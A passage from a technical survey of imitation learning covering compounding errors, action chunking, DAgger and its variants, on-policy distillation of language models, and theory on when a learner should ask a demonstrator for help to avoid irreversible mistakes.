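Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding directly in the table-leg task. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without hidden behaviour, the policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding mattered. The best number of actions changed little between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, or after three rounds of human-gated DAgger, which adds corrections from the points where the policy went wrong. Giving the policy a longer memory had a much larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations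 from the program with hidden behaviour, policies that received 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 per cent success. The best policy with two images carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6 per cent.

The studies disagree about how much of chunking's benefit comes from reduced compounding. Lazzati and colleagues give reduced compounding a larger role, because they found that chunking did not generally help most in the tasks where the demonstrator depended most on the past. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task and Zeng and colleagues saw a clear sign of compounding only in their smallest dataset. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helped in Tool Hang even with a demonstrator that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect this result came from too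 little data, or from keeping only the successful episodes of a demonstrator that failed about 30 per cent of the time. However, Zeng and colleagues tested their remedies for compounding mainly on one task, so their ranking of the causes may not hold for others.

### How often a small deviation grows

The guarantee for chunking assumes that small deviations fade while a chunk runs. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. From a given state, Goyal changed one action by about a trained policy's typical error, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured how far the robot's path moved from the original. Goyal classed a state as stable if the fitted rate of change would at least halve the deviation over the period measured, and as unstable if it would at least double it, provided it was statistically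 clear whether the deviation was shrinking or growing.

Over 24 steps, at most 5.5 per cent of the states in any test were stable. Between 3 and 31 per cent were unstable, depending on the task and where the states came from, and the rest were neither. Over the first eight steps, 40 to 85 per cent were unstable. Deviations typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Some of the early growth may just be the arm carrying out the faulty command.

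This pattern fits neither the steady fading that Zhang and colleagues assume nor the unlimited growth of the worst cases. Deviations also rarely shrank when the policy chose a new action at every step, with only 3 to 88 states per task stable in that test. However, Goyal introduced one error at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how a series of errors adds up. It also measured distance from the original path, and a robot can complete its task away from that path.

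### What a failed run can reveal

A robot may make its decisive mistake in a familiar state, before it drifts into unfamiliar ones. Lazzati and colleagues describe demonstrations in which people opening a drawer paused at the handle before pulling. A policy that used only the current image couldn't tell how long it had already waited. On a held-out recording, its error was about the same as a delayed policy's except around the pause, where it was much higher. When the policy controlled the robot, it went wrong at the same point and then drifted into unfamiliar states. Compounding made the failure worse, but preventing compounding would not have taught the policy when to pull.

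Other failures involve no drift. In the table-leg task, some robots hovered over the leg and repeated a reasonable approach movement until time ran out. Human-gated DAgger mostly corrected missed insertions and failed attempts to screw in the leg, but it did not remove this repetition. If corrections in the states an imitator reaches fix a failure, missing coverage of those states probably contributed to it. Compounding may still play a part when corrections fail, because they may contain the same hidden pauses as the original demonstrations.

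A higher failure rate in longer tasks is also ambiguous evidence that errors compound. Foster and colleagues trained imitators to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and the imitators did worse on longer sequences. But the demonstrator networks were also more complex for longer sequences, so the imitators had a harder policy to learn.

In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of their hard stable system, a policy's error on held-out recordings kept falling during training while its performance in use got worse, which is harder to explain without compounding. Even random actions did better than the learned policies, because the system damped the effects of those actions. The researchers had built the system to amplify an imitator's mistakes, so the experiment shows that compounding can cause such failures, but not how often it does in ordinary robots.

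## DAgger and training on the learner's own states

The bound uTε is useful only if the error rate ε is low on the states the imitator visits, and nobody knows which states those are until the imitator acts. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, therefore lets the imitator act and records what the demonstrator would have done in each state the imitator reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2011, and researchers now use versions of it to train language models.

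### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds, adding examples to a single dataset. Each example pairs a state with the demonstrator's action in that state. Round i has five steps.

1. Set β_i, the probability that the demonstrator controls any given step. It is normally 1 in round 1, when there is no trained imitator yet.
2. Run the task a few times from the start. At each step the demonstrator acts with probability β_i, and otherwise the current imitator acts.
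3. Query the demonstrator about every state that came up, whoever was in control, and record its answer as the label.
4. Add these examples to those from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new imitator on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, the engineers test all the imitators and keep the best one. In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round, which makes that round plain behaviour cloning, and 0 afterwards, so the imitator acts alone. β can also fall gradually, for example by half each round, so that poor early imitators don't fill the collection with states a better one would never visit.

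Two earlier algorithms by Ross and Bagnell also trained on the imitator's own states but were less practical. One trained a separate policy for every step, which would require 2,250 policies for ALVINN's half-mile drive. The other, SMILe, produced a random mixture of the policies from all its rounds, including the bad ones.

### Two rounds with the van

In round 1, the driver drives the half mile and the computer records 2,250 frames, all from near the middle of the road. Models C and D from the earlier example fit these frames equally well, because they differ only on the verge, where C steers back and D continues straight. Suppose training produces D.

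In round 2, D steers the van, and the driver has a second steering wheel that is recorded but doesn't steer the van. After 900 frames a gust pushes the van onto the verge, and D keeps steering straight ahead for the remaining 1,350 frames, while the driver turns the second wheel towards the road throughout. The collection now has 4,500 examples. C is right on all of them and D is wrong on 1,350, so retraining selects C, which will steer back when a gust hits the van in round 3.

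Keeping the frames from round 1 helps because 60 per cent of the labels in round 2 are sharp turns to one side. A policy trained on round 2 alone might learn to turn that way everywhere if it is too simple to tell the verge from the road. In the pooled collection, such turns make up 30 per cent of the labels.

### From low regret to low error

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, which studies a player who makes decisions in rounds and learns how each one is scored only after making it. Regret is the player's average loss minus the average loss of the best single decision, chosen with hindsight. Suppose an imitator has error rates of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 in three rounds, and the best fixed policy would have averaged 0.04. The imitator's average is 0.15, so its regret is 0.11. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an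 opponent chooses the losses.

Ross and colleagues treat DAgger as such a game by letting the decision in round i be the imitator π_i. The loss of any policy in that round is its error on the states that π_i reached. Retraining on the pooled examples then amounts to choosing the policy with the lowest total loss so far, a method called follow-the-leader. The argument for the simplest version of DAgger has four steps.

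1. The loss of π_i in its own round is its error rate on its own states.
2. Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy on the pooled states from all N rounds, and let γ_N be the regret. The N imitators' error rates on their own states then average ε_N + γ_N.
3. At least one of the imitators is no worse than the average, so its error rate on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.
4. By the recoverability bound, this imitator's extra cost is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N).

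The regret of follow-the-leader is of order (ln N)/N if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola when the policy's parameters change. After on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithms, the regret contributes only a constant, and the bound becomes uTε_N plus that constant.

If the demonstrator still controls some steps, the recorded states are not exactly those the imitator would reach alone. Ross and colleagues show that the state probabilities in the two cases differ by at most 2Tβ_i in total, so the average of β over the rounds has to approach zero.

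For the half-mile drive with u = 50, uT is 112,500, so the theorem would call for roughly a hundred thousand drives, ignoring constants. In practice DAgger has needed far fewer rounds, and the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method works than for predicting how long it takes. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models*, point out that the theorem holds for the average imitator in the sequence, or for one picked at random, but not necessarily for the last one, so it is worth testing them all.

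### When no policy in the class fits

If one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly, ε_N is zero. But behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss also does well then, and Foster and colleagues showed that querying the demonstrator can't improve on it in the worst case. DAgger is more useful when none of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly.

Cheng and colleagues split the bound into the regret, which falls with more rounds, and a misfit term, which doesn't. The misfit term is the lowest average error that a single candidate can achieve on the states the imitators reach, for the worst sequence of imitators the algorithm could run. With u = 50 and a misfit of 0.01, the bound allows 1,125 bad steps in the half-mile drive, half the total, however long training goes on. Still, this number grows in proportion to T, whereas the number of bad steps made by a cloned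 imitator with the same misfit can grow with T². *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that in tasks where the imitator has only partial information about the state, the error of cloned policies rose steeply with the horizon, and that of DAgger's policies rose less.

Misfit also makes the regret term harder to reduce. The natural loss is the number of wrong actions, but it isn't convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as a policy's parameters change. Engineers usually train with a smooth substitute, but the policy that minimises the substitute may not be the one with the fewest wrong actions. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) prove that for any horizon of three steps or more, there is a task in which the regret never shrinks, however the imitator picks one candidate per round. Picking at random doesn't help, because the states in each round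 depend on the candidate picked. Li and Zhang instead let the imitator use policies that mix several candidates. The loss is then a linear function of the mixing weights, so the standard no-regret methods work again.

### A kart, a platform game and handwritten words

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three problems in 2011, using policies that were very simple by today's standards. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear formula turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering angle five times a second. A person supplied the labels, and each round was one lap of about 1,000 frames on a track that floats in space. After 15 rounds, the kart trained with DAgger no longer fell off. The kart trained with SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Recording more laps of the person's driving did not improve behaviour cloning, because those laps were nearly all alike.

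The demonstrator in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of any move. The imitator had only features of the screen and its own recent history. Training ran for 20 rounds, with 5,000 examples collected in each. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumps well before reaching one and so never shows how to get away from it. DAgger's imitators learned to get unstuck, and travelled an average of 2,980 units with the simplest version and 3,030 when β halved each round, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Ross and colleagues suggest that halving β did slightly better because the planner's occasional moves freed Mario, which made the early examples more varied. The remaining distance to the end of the stage is probably due in part to misfit, since a linear rule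 working from the screen can't do everything the planner does.

The last test was to read about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter, using the program's guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. A program that read each letter separately got 82 per cent of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as the clue, which corresponds to behaviour cloning, raised this to 83.6 per cent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 per cent by training with the program's own guesses as clues. DAgger had less to gain here than in the other tests, because a mistake can affect later letters only through the clue it gives to the next one.

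### Teachers that correct a student's own text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Engineers often use behaviour cloning to train a small model, the student, on text written by a stronger model, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration.

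The score in that post is a penalty equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability for the token to the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the penalty is ln 50, or about 3.9. Averaged over the student's choices, the penalty is KL(student‖teacher). Fitting recorded demonstrations does not keep the divergence in this direction small.

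Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the developers of the Qwen3 models on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A student trained on the teacher's text scored 55.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised this to 67.6 per cent using 17,920 GPU hours, whereas on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent with 1,800. In the lab's own replication, on-policy distillation raised a student from 60 to 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated by extrapolation that cloning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent. These results show that on-policy distillation is efficient, but not how much of the gain comes from less compounding, because a score on every token also carries far more information than a single reward at the end.

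*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) looked at compounding more directly. The students were software agents, which fix faults in real programs by searching files, editing code and running tests over many turns. At each turn, either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns fell during training. The teacher supplied the label at every turn. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for such agents.

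| Student | Untrained | Behaviour cloning | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 29.8 |

DAgger leads on-policy distillation by about 18 of 466 tasks at the smaller size. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so this lead is only suggestive, though DAgger also leads at the larger size. Li and colleagues also measured KL(student‖teacher) on text that the smaller student wrote itself. With behaviour cloning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The theory predicts this pattern if cloning improves the student on the teacher's states but makes it worse on its own.

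Labels on the student's own text can also help when the teacher sometimes slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer this as an explanation of why on-policy distillation beats cloning even when student and teacher have the same design, where misfit can't be the reason. If a teacher slips with probability 0.2 at each of 31 steps, only about one recording in a thousand is free of slips, and everything after a slip may be useless. They prove that the number of recordings needed to match the slip-free teacher can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With queries on the student's own states, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially.

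They tested this with small networks that added 31 numbers and kept the remainder after division by 7. The teacher erred with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. A student that always wrote its most probable token, and had the teacher label the result, reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation, where the student samples its tokens and so makes extra errors, both learned nothing from more than a million interactions. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest, in line with Foster and colleagues' theorem.

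### Labels for states the demonstrator would never reach

DAgger requires the demonstrator to give a sensible answer in any state the imitator reaches. Cheng and colleagues note that the demonstrator is therefore usually a program. The planner in the Mario experiment could work out a good move from any state. Labeling frames from a van that doesn't respond to the labels is harder for a person, who can't see whether the chosen steering angle would have been enough to correct the van's course.

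A teacher language model can give next-token probabilities after any text, so labels are always available, but they may not correct the student's mistakes. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that started the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it.

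In that example the early penalties were enough to identify the mistake. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when wrong text dominates the training. The researchers chose 904 mathematics problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter student often or always failed, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored the student's attempts. The student's KL divergence from the teacher fell during training, but its accuracy on AIME'24 did not improve. Accuracy dropped in all eight training set-ups that the researchers counted.

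The size of the drop is very uncertain. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and repeated tests of the untrained student gave scores from 40.0 to 46.7 per cent. Three repeats of one training set-up changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. A software fault is unlikely, because training with the same software raised another student's score from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent on easier problems. But that comparison can't isolate the cause, because the student, the teacher and the problems were all different.

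Yang and colleagues think that a teacher given a faulty argument tends to continue it instead of repairing it. This would fit DAgger's bound, which is weak when the demonstrator can't recover from the imitator's mistakes. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) reports that a teacher's uncertainty shrank as it continued its own text, but not along the student's continuations.

A teacher with better test scores can make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Zuo and colleagues paired a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had improved with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that had not had that training. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own version from before reinforcement learning as the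 teacher had almost the same effect. The imitation succeeded, since the student came to write as its teacher would. The researchers also found that the scores a teacher gives the student's text become less reliable further into the text, which is a concern for long tasks.

When single labels are unhelpful, the demonstrator can instead take over and finish the task. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student begin a software task and a stronger model take over at a random turn among the first 30, then kept the runs that passed the tests. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these runs and 961 complete runs by the stronger model solved 23 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than one trained on 2,000 complete runs. The no-regret guarantee does not apply to this method, because the states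 after the handover are not the student's own.

In each run, the student's turns provided situations to learn from, but only the stronger model's turns served as examples to copy. Training on the student's turns as well lowered the success rate of the best 32-billion-parameter model in the study from 40.0 to 31.8 per cent, almost back to the 31.2 per cent it had before this training.

### Restarts and affordable mistakes

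Each round of DAgger restarts the task. In Super Tux Kart, the game also put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, so a fall had no consequence beyond being recorded in the results. Similarly, a bad draft from a language model does no harm, and a computer can restore any piece of text exactly.

The guarantee also relies on restarts, because it limits the average loss over all the rounds, and a few terrible early drives barely affect that average if thousands of good ones follow. Cohen and colleagues' agent has only one car, so if it wrecks the car in round 2, it can't drive any later rounds.

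Predicting the next round's losses can reduce the number of rounds needed. These losses are partly predictable because the road and the driver stay the same from round to round, and Cheng and colleagues predict them with a learned model of the vehicle. If the model can represent the real vehicle, the regret falls to the order of 1/N² instead of (ln N)/N. Some of the practice then takes place in simulation, although the model still has to learn from real drives.

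Letting the demonstrator act part of the time gives limited protection. The imitator that swerves with probability 0.001 at each step has an 89 per cent chance of swerving at least once in the half-mile drive if it acts alone. With β = 0.5, the driver makes half of the 2,250 decisions, and the chance is still 68 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the driver would have to make more than 99 per cent of the decisions. Because the random draw doesn't depend on the state, the driver is no more likely to have control at the edge of a ravine than on an empty stretch of road.

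## Rules for deciding when to ask

A query rule replaces DAgger's random draw with a condition on the current situation. If the condition holds, the imitator queries the demonstrator, and otherwise it acts by itself. Ideally the condition would hold exactly when the imitator is about to make a serious mistake. The imitator can't know this without asking, so every rule relies on indirect evidence that a mistake is likely.

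### Predicting the imitator's error

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second neural network to predict when the first, the imitator, will be wrong. The error is the squared difference between the imitator's steering angle and the demonstrator's, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the second network predicts an error above a threshold τ, the demonstrator drives. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, a difference of 0.05 in steering angle, which classed about 22 per cent of the first training examples as unsafe. The demonstrator labels only the frames that the second network classes as unsafe, which is much less work than in DAgger.

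Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with a program as the demonstrator. A cloned policy combined with the error predictor completed all its laps on three new tracks. The demonstrator drove for 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the imitator completed the laps without help. A human driver would need some warning before taking over, so they also trained a predictor to estimate errors one second ahead, and saw a similar trend.

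### Disagreement within an ensemble

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, objected that a single error threshold is too strict far from danger and too lax near it. An imitator can also agree with the demonstrator by chance in a state it knows nothing about. They replaced the single network with an ensemble, meaning several networks trained for the same task, and let the imitator act only if two conditions hold:

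- the variance of the networks' actions is at most χ;
- the squared difference between their average action and the demonstrator's action is at most τ.

Suppose five networks each propose a steering angle for a van. In the middle of the road, the angles are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, with a variance of 0.0002. On the verge, they are −0.1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.084. If the variance threshold χ is 0.02, the imitator is allowed to drive in the middle of the road but not on the verge.

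Checking the second condition requires the demonstrator's action, so only the first can reduce the number of queries. *CubeDAgger* (2025) says that in the full method the demonstrator supplies an action at every step, which avoids the delay of deciding whether to take over.

Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, setting the thresholds so that the imitator could act in the same share of states under each. The variance condition kept the imitator near states that the demonstrator had labelled. The error condition also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its action happened to agree with the demonstrator's. In a simulated running task, the variance condition produced better imitators for the same loss of performance during training.

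### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

A rule that checks one threshold at every step can hand control back and forth many times. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measures the burden on the person as L × (number of handovers) + (number of actions the person takes), where L is the time one handover takes. Each period of help takes two handovers, one to the person and one back. If L = 5, helping ten times for two actions each gives a burden of 5 × 20 + 20 = 120, while helping twice for ten actions each gives 5 × 4 + 20 = 40.

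Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger asks for help when a trained predictor gives a probability of at least one half that the error exceeds a threshold. But it returns control to the robot only when the actual difference between the person's action and the robot's proposed action falls below a second, lower threshold. The person is acting at that stage, so the robot can compare the two actions directly and needs no prediction. During training, LazyDAgger also adds noise to the person's actions so that the recordings cover more states.

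Hoque and colleagues tested each rule in ten trials on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The policy did not learn during the trials.

| Rule | Successful trials | Handovers | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

With the SafeDAgger rule, the robot often took control back before the person had finished the difficult part. Over the ten trials, LazyDAgger required nine more human actions than SafeDAgger, but fewer than half as many handovers.

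### Leaving the decision to the person

In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the imitator, takes over when they judge that it has entered an unsafe situation, and hands control back once it is safe again. Only the person's actions during these interventions become new training examples. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues introduced the method in *HG-DAgger* (2018) because people steer poorly when the car responds to their steering only some of the time or not at all.

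Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained with this method had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that there was too little driving for these differences to be strong statistical evidence.

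The person has to watch all the time and react quickly, which is impractical with a fleet of robots. Kelly and colleagues therefore also used the interventions to set a threshold on disagreement among an ensemble of networks. They recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values. In the simulated driving task, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states above this threshold as when it started in states below it. However, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor caused dangerous areas to be classed as safe.

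### Confident and wrong

Both of LazyDAgger's failures in the fabric task happened because the robot did not ask for help when its action was far from what the person would have done. Better rules for ending an intervention can't prevent such failures, because no intervention has started.

An ensemble can fail in the same way, because disagreement warns of an error only if at least one member predicts a different action from the others. Suppose all five networks learn model D, which steers straight ahead on the verge. Their variance there is zero, so the imitator carries on towards the ditch without asking for help. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, found a real case in one version of the Atari game Freeway. The demonstrator took the same action in every training state, and copies of the policy trained on those demonstrations never disagreed enough to trigger a stop.

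Familiar states can also be dangerous. Menda and colleagues assume that demonstrators avoid danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be near it. They concede that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the task requires precise movement close to failure. A robot that feeds a person may have seen the spoon near a mouth hundreds of times, but a small error there could still injure the person.

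*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore added an estimate of risk. The robot queries if its ensemble's variance is above one threshold, or if its estimated risk of not completing the task is above another. The person sets both thresholds by choosing a rough budget for queries. With a budget of 5 per cent, each threshold is the level that 5 per cent of past states exceeded. In experiments that allowed queries after training, the robot completed every trial, both in simulation and when routing a real cable. But the risk estimate is also learned, and Hoque and colleagues trust it only near the states it was trained on.

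### Why rare queries can't prevent catastrophe in general

These rules have worked in particular tasks, but they don't guarantee that the imitator will avoid a mistake it can't undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when such a guarantee is possible in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of T steps, the imitator receives an input and either acts or queries the demonstrator. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps. Regret is the demonstrator's chance minus the imitator's. The imitator never observes the probabilities and learns only from queries.

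Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalisation, which makes experience useful in similar situations. If the agent takes an action that the demonstrator chose for a different input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the demonstrator's choice for the current input by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a constant.

Even so, if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, there are always tasks in which the imitator's regret approaches 1 as T grows. In these tasks, the imitator is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the demonstrator is perfectly safe. An example with L = 1 and a million steps shows how this happens.

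1. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1. Divide this range into 10,000 equal sections, and in each one toss a coin to decide which of two actions is safe.
2. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1/20,000. Local generalisation doesn't allow a greater danger in such a narrow section.
3. An imitator that makes 1,000 queries learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it can only guess, so it is wrong about 450,000 times.
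4. A wrong guess causes a catastrophe with probability 1/40,000 on average. The chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The proof requires many more sections than queries, so that most sections remain unexplored, but many fewer sections than steps, so that the small risks add up. If there were a million sections, even an imitator that was always wrong would survive with probability at least 61 per cent. When the number of queries grows more slowly than T, some number of sections always meets both requirements.

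### When asking about unfamiliar inputs is enough

The example works because the demonstrator's policy can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for demonstrators whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible assignment of two actions. The policies "brake if the gap ahead is below a certain distance" have VC dimension 1, because any policy that brakes at one gap also brakes at every narrower gap. The policies in the example have VC dimension 10,000, one for each section.

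The result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The imitator then follows these steps:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight, pick one at random in proportion to the weights, and note the action it proposes.
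2. Find the nearest stored input at which the demonstrator took that same action. If it is further away than a set distance, query the demonstrator, follow its action and store the answer.
3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. At a small random share of steps, query anyway and reduce the weights of the policies that were wrong.

The random queries limit how many mistakes the imitator makes, and the distance check limits how much danger each one can add. If the imitator acts without asking, the demonstrator took the same action at a nearby input, so by local generalisation the added danger is at most L times the distance.

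The set distance shrinks as the planned number of steps, T, grows. If we ignore constants and logarithms, inputs with n dimensions allow about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each with an added risk of about T^(−2/(2n+1)). The total added risk is therefore about T^(−1/(2n+1)), which approaches zero as T grows. The number of queries is about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a query also approaches zero.

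With one dimension and a million steps, this means about 100 mistakes, each with an added risk of 1/10,000. The total risk is 1 per cent, with 100,000 queries. With ten dimensions, the total risk is about 52 per cent, with about 720,000 queries. The theorem therefore shows that safe independence is possible in the long run, but its guarantee is weak for a robot with many sensors.

### Mistakes that lead to worse situations

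The 2024 result compares the imitator and the demonstrator on the same inputs, so it doesn't account for the fact that a bad action may lead the imitator into worse situations than the demonstrator's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. An agent can't tell which is which without help. Some earlier theories defined success only by how well an agent did in the states it had reached, so an agent in Hell counted as successful because no action there was better than any other.

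The 2025 paper instead runs the imitator and the demonstrator separately from the same starting state and compares their total rewards, where the reward is at most 1 per step. The imitator never gets to restart, so if it goes to Hell and the demonstrator goes to Heaven, the regret is nearly T. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm similar to the one above keeps both the regret and the number of queries to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average of each per step approaches zero as T grows.

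The proof splits the regret into two parts by considering what the demonstrator would do in the states that the imitator reaches. One part measures how much worse the imitator's states are than the demonstrator's, and the other measures how much worse its actions are in those states. Each wrong action can change the probabilities of the next state only slightly, because the imitator acts alone only in familiar states. Each change can affect every later step, so the regret is at most about T times the sum of the changes.

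The T²ε bound also multiplies a sum of errors by T, but here the sum approaches zero as T grows, so the product grows more slowly than T. The quadratic limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved doesn't apply because this imitator can always query.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, complete observations of the state and a policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy. It must also measure the distance between situations perfectly. A robot that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one would act without asking, as LazyDAgger's robot did. Starting with recorded demonstrations might greatly reduce the number of queries, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

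### An advisor who avoids traps

An imitator with these guarantees does about as well as its demonstrator. In 2019, Kosoy proposed delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can do better than the advisor it asks. The agent keeps a finite number of hypotheses about its environment, updates their probabilities by Bayesian inference, and can delegate an action to the advisor.

According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy assumes that the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. An action is safe if it doesn't lead into a trap, a situation from which the agent can never recover its prospects. The advisor may still choose badly most of the time. If it takes the best action in some state with probability 0.01, the agent would have to delegate there 100 times on average to see that action once. After that, the agent knows the action is safe and can take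 it more often than the advisor does.

In the long run, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible. This guarantee depends heavily on the advisor, since one that occasionally enters traps would make unsafe actions look safe. It also assumes a finite number of states, and the regret bound grows in proportion to that number. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but their imitator is only guaranteed to approach the demonstrator's performance.

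### Stopping when the dynamics have shifted

An imitator trained in one environment sometimes has to act in another where the same actions have different effects, as when a car trained on dry roads has to drive in snow. Goel and colleagues give the imitator ordinary demonstrations from the first environment and recordings from the second that show only the states the demonstrator visited. Dashcam footage, for example, shows where a car went but not how the driver steered. The imitator has to learn a policy and a rule for when to stop. It should rarely stop in the first environment, and in the second it should do about as well as the demonstrator until it stops.

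For deterministic policies, the method starts with all candidate policies that match every recorded action. It chooses one to act and a few others as validators, and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. If model D drives the van and model C is a validator, the van stops when it reaches the verge.

The demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates, but the imitator doesn't know which. Using every candidate as a validator would be safe, but the van might stop constantly. Goel and colleagues prove that a small number is enough. Suppose we draw ten policies at random from the same distribution and use nine as validators. At most one of the ten can disagree before all the others, and the tenth is as likely as any other to be that one, so the chance that it disagrees before every validator is at most one in ten. A result from game theory extends this bound to every candidate,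 including the demonstrator's policy, if the method draws the validators from a suitable distribution. The number of validators needed depends on how often we tolerate stopping too late, but not on the length of the task.

If policies act partly at random, small differences between them are normal, so the rule keeps a separate total for each validator of the squared Hellinger distances between it and the acting policy. The rule stops when any total exceeds a set limit.

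Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, with 30 demonstrations from the original environment. When the imitator stopped, the demonstrator took over. The table shows the share of the performance gap between the imitator alone and the demonstrator that these takeovers closed in the changed environment. It also shows how often the imitator stopped in the original environment.

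| Environment | Gap closed (%) | Episodes with a stop in the original environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40 per cent heavier | 99.8 | 2.4 |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98 | 6.2 |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89 | 2.4 |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61 | 3.5 |
| Two-legged walker, weaker motors | 51 | 1.6 |

Choosing validators carefully mattered less than the theory might suggest. In the pendulum task, carefully chosen validators closed 99.8 per cent of the gap and randomly chosen ones closed 73 per cent, but in the other four environments, random validators and a simple ensemble rule did about equally well. The validators' ability to disagree mattered more. For the walker, ordinary copies of the policy closed 16 per cent of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with the policy on the new recordings closed 51 per cent.

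Stopping did not help when the walker received a single shove at the start, because the later states looked like those in the original environment. In one version of Space Invaders, the imitator stopped so late that handing over to the demonstrator gave worse results than letting the imitator continue.

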